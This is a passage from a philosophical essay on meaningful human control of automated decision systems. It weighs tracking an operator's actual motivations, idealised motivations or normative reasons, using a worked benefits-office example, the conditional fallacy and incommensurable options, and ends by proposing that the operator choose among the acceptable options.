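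Kozlovski quotes a 2025 paper by Fazl Barez and colleagues, which warns that a model's written reasoning can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its decision. An inspector therefore can't rely on the model's explanation and has to run experiments, varying the reasons and watching the decision. To judge the results, she needs to know what the right decision would have been. If the target is what the passenger actually wanted, the passenger can tell her, but if it is the passenger's ideal motivations, somebody has to construct the answer.

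### A hundred files

An invented example shows how much can depend on the construction. Nadia supervises software that processes housing benefit applications. The software has two settings. Setting A can clear 100 files a day, with 8 wrongful refusals. The more cautious setting B can clear 60, with 2 wrongful refusals. Nadia values each cleared file at 1 and each wrongful refusal at minus 3.

Suppose she then learns that some people lose their homes when the office wrongly refuses their applications, and she now counts each wrongful refusal at minus 10. Later she also learns how waiting affects people whose files nobody has cleared, and she counts a cleared file at 2.

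| What Nadia knows | Value of A | Value of B | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she knows now | 100 − 24 = 76 | 60 − 6 = 54 | A |
| Also what refusals do | 100 − 80 = 20 | 60 − 20 = 40 | B |
| Also what waiting does | 200 − 80 = 120 | 120 − 20 = 100 | A |

Software that tracked Nadia's actual motivations would choose A, as would software that tracked the motivations she would have after learning both pieces of information. Software that tracked the motivations she would have after learning only one would choose B. A designer therefore can't assume that each added fact brings the software closer to what a fully informed Nadia would want.

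The arithmetic shows why. If c is the value of a cleared file and r the cost of a wrongful refusal, the difference between the settings is

(100c − 8r) − (60c − 2r) = 40c − 6r,

so A is better exactly when r is less than about 6.7 times c. Nadia's ratio starts at 3, rises to 10 and falls to 5. Had she learned about waiting first, it would have fallen to 1.5 and then risen to 5, and she would have preferred A throughout. Two designers who each gave her one extra fact could therefore build software that behaves differently, and each could truthfully say that it followed a better-informed Nadia. A further fact might move her across the line again, and nothing in the calculation tells a designer when the last relevant fact is in.

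Designers can still inform operators. Nadia can't wait for full information before she clears any files, and the facts about refusals matter even if other facts do too. A designer could tell her about both refusals and waiting, then ask how many cleared files would make up for one wrongful refusal. She would only need to say whether the number is more or less than about seven. Her answer would be an actual motivation, and an inspector could check that the software acts on it.

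An idealisation also involves more than information. Smith requires an ideal person's desires to be systematically justifiable, but Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, argues that rational deliberation doesn't require this. Nadia might care more about refusals to families than to single people without being able to fit this into a wider set of principles. Whether her ideal self would still care more about families depends on whether Smith or Hills is right, which data about Nadia can't settle.

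### When becoming ideal changes the reasons

Suppose the designers do settle on full information and flawless reasoning. Nadia is tired and makes mistakes, so she has good reason to ask a colleague to look over a sample of refusals. A fully informed Nadia would already know which refusals are wrong and wouldn't need a second opinion. Software that imitated this ideal Nadia would never send a file for review.

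Robert Johnson discussed this kind of problem in *Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy* (1999). The simplest theory of ideal motivations has the form

S has a reason to do X if and only if (S is ideal □→ S wants to do X).

The fallacy is overlooking that making S ideal may change whether S has the reason. In Johnson's example, a man believes he is James Bond. He has a reason to see a psychiatrist, but if he were fully rational, he wouldn't have the delusion and so wouldn't want treatment for it. More generally, the theory implies that nobody has a reason to become more rational, since a fully rational person has no such desire.

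Smith's advice model answers this by asking what the ideal self would want the actual person to do. The ideal Nadia can want the tired Nadia to ask for a review, and the sane man can want his deluded self to see a psychiatrist. Johnson and other critics doubt that such advice still gives internal reasons. As long as the man is sure that he is Bond, he can't go to the psychiatrist on the grounds that he is deluded, so this reason could never explain his going.

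One answer is that the same visit can be described in many ways. The man might go because his wife asked him to, or to look after his health, and a rational version of him could have those motivations too. This seems right in many cases, but it works only if he has some other suitable motivation.

Johnson's reply matters less for designing a machine than for a theory of reasons, because the software can send files for review whether or not the thought of her own fallibility could move Nadia to send them. But if nothing could move her to want the review, it is harder to say that the software is following *her* motivations, which was the appeal of tracking ideal motivations instead of normative reasons.

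Introducing an adviser can also change the motivations of the person being advised. Hyun's *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* describes Mrs. Prideful, who would lose all her ordinary motivations, even the motivation to eat when hungry, if she realised she was dealing with someone far more rational than herself. A theory that based her reasons on her motivations after such a meeting would imply that she has no reason to eat. The case is fanciful, but designers could make a similar mistake if they simulated a long conversation between an operator and a perfect adviser and then recorded what the operator wanted, because those wants might be an effect of being lectured.

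### Could one person compare all her possible lives?

Full information raises another difficulty when the choice concerns how someone's life should go. Comparing two lives fairly may require knowing what each is like to live, not just reading about them. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that any one person could know this about all the lives open to her.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) uses the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of life are available. Someone who has experienced many others can't learn first-hand what the Amish person's life is like, because not knowing the alternatives is part of it. One could imagine her living each life in turn, forgetting it before the next, and regaining all her memories at the end. Sobel doubted that she would then be a reliable judge, because she would have to take in many conflicting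 memories at once, and her view of one life might depend on what she remembers of the others.

Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that appreciating some lives requires character traits that make it hard to appreciate others. A solitary scholar and a gregarious politician differ in character as well as information. A person with the capacities to understand both lives might resemble neither of them, in which case it is unclear why either should defer to her.

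These objections matter less for a car or a benefits office than for a theory of the good life. Williams's man doesn't have to compare lives to learn that his bottle contains petrol. Nadia would learn a lot from a day with families who are waiting for a decision, without having to become someone else. The objections matter more for software that advises people on careers, medical treatment or where to live. Designers of such software might also be the most tempted to appeal to what the user would want if she knew everything.

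A defender of full information can also stop requiring a single verdict. A person may be well informed in several ways, depending on the order in which she learns things and which of them she dwells on. If some well-informed versions of her would choose one life and others another, perhaps neither life is better for her. That is a reasonable view about lives, but it doesn't settle which option software should pick when it has to choose.

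### When the reasons don't decide

Kozlovski argues that the same difficulty often arises in tracking normative reasons. He starts from what Joseph Raz called "the basic belief", that people usually have several options, each of which they could reasonably choose or reasonably turn down. Raz's example is someone who must commit permanently to a career in law or as a clarinettist. She may know all the relevant facts and still find neither career better.

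Neither career is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. Philosophers often test for equality by imagining a small improvement to one option. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law better, but most people in her position wouldn't think that an extra hundred euros a year settled the matter. Raz calls such options incommensurate, and Kozlovski says that in these cases the reasons underdetermine the choice.

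The test isn't conclusive, because one career might be better even if she can't tell which, and a small rise in salary wouldn't settle the matter for her then either. Raz thinks the standards of comparison are incomplete, so no further knowledge would help. Other philosophers think they are vague. On that view, a person can settle the question by adopting one of several legitimate precise meanings, as she might decide what counts as bald when comparing two men with thinning hair. Chang holds that the options are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and that a person's commitment can create a reason in such cases.

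Kozlovski treats the lack of a common unit as a separate issue. There is no unit of justice, but a policy that rejects immigrants because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas. The lack of a unit therefore doesn't prevent every comparison, but it makes it doubtful that adding up scores can rank every pair of options.

Kozlovski's main illustration is a mutiny. Soldiers rebel over unpaid wages, bad conditions or extended service, and their commander must decide how to respond. In the past, commanders have negotiated with mutineers, punished them harshly and sometimes executed them. The commander has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski considers it absurd to build a system that gives each consideration a precise weight and calculates the ideal response. In his view, several responses are valid, and more information or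 computing power would not reveal a best one.

A defender of such systems can answer that whatever the commander does implies some trade-off. But the trade-off need not have existed before she decided, and she might reasonably decide the next mutiny differently. We can still rule out some responses without a precise weighing, such as executing soldiers for politely asking for their wages.

If Kozlovski is right, the normative reasons a system tracks will often fail to determine a single option. A moral operational design domain helps by excluding some options and considerations, but several acceptable options may remain, and the reasons of the people who draw its boundaries may allow more than one boundary. Tracking ideal motivations doesn't avoid the problem, because even someone who responds perfectly to reasons can't use them to choose between options when they don't favor one.

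His objection to the proximity scale is less convincing. He suggests that giving each reason a numerical proximity value would let the system always compare reasons, but only because designers had invented a unit that may not exist. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio need only an order, however, and they order reasons by how closely they influence behaviour, not by how much they matter. Their algorithm can therefore choose without a common unit of importance, but the choice may be arbitrary. If keeping the troops fed is a more distal aim than punishing the ringleaders, the algorithm puts food first, even though being more distal doesn't make an aim more important.

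Engineers often still need numbers. One proposition accompanying Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), is that cars that respond to human reasons require mechanisms to "quantify the reasons" behind people's actions. Kozlovski would presumably say the same about Nadia's numbers as about the mutiny. There may be no fact about whether a wrongful refusal is 5 or 10 times as important as a cleared file, in which case her figures don't measure anything that already existed. They can still be useful as a record of a decision, as long as everyone knows that someone made it.

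Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related worry in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that putting people's preferences on a single scale of utility ignores the possibility that human values are incommensurable, and they propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit the systems' social roles. Such standards could require Nadia's software to treat similar applicants alike, but they probably wouldn't determine whether it should use setting A or setting B.

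### Letting the operator choose

When the reasons leave several options open, the operator's actual choice could decide between them. Let E be the set of options that the reasons leave open, and let C(a) mean that the operator chooses option a. The tracking condition would then be:

(a ∈ E and C(a)) □→ D(a)

¬(a ∈ E and C(a)) □→ ¬D(a)

The system does what the operator chooses if the choice is acceptable, and otherwise does nothing. Unlike the original condition, this lets the system act even when reasons favour no single option. This condition is also easier to check than a complete ranking. An inspector can change the operator's choice among acceptable options and see whether the system follows, then ask for an unacceptable option and see whether it declines. The inspector still has to know which options are acceptable, and that depends on normative reasons or ideal motivations.

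By hypothesis, the reasons allow either result, so the case for following the operator's choice rather than a coin toss has to rest on the value of control. If the system follows her choice, its behaviour depends on what a person decided, and she can take the decision as her own. If Chang is right, her commitment may even give her a new reason, which an ideal self's hypothetical choice could not do.

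This works only if Nadia makes the choice herself instead of just clicking to accept a recommendation. Kozlovski mentions a proposal by Bryce Goodman that AI systems should make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle a choice. Kozlovski objects that this would severely limit the systems' usefulness if such cases are common, and suggests the systems might detect these cases and refer them to a person. A company could also ask its operators to settle recurring trade-offs in advance, so that Nadia would choose a setting once a month instead of for each file.

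Detecting these cases will be difficult. When software rates two options about the same, the reasons may allow either, or the software may lack a fact that would decide between them. It should ask the operator to choose in the first situation, and look for the fact or tell her it is missing in the second. An operator who doesn't know which situation she is in may think she is expressing her values when she is only guessing.

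Nadia's choice also has less authority when the consequences fall on others. The future lawyer or clarinettist will live with her own decision, so nobody has a better claim to make it, but Nadia won't be among the people who lose their homes or wait for months. Even if the reasons allow either setting, applicants can complain if the setting changes with each new supervisor. The benefits office could hear from applicants, choose one setting for everybody, and publish it. An actual choice would still settle the matter, but the office would make it instead of the operator.
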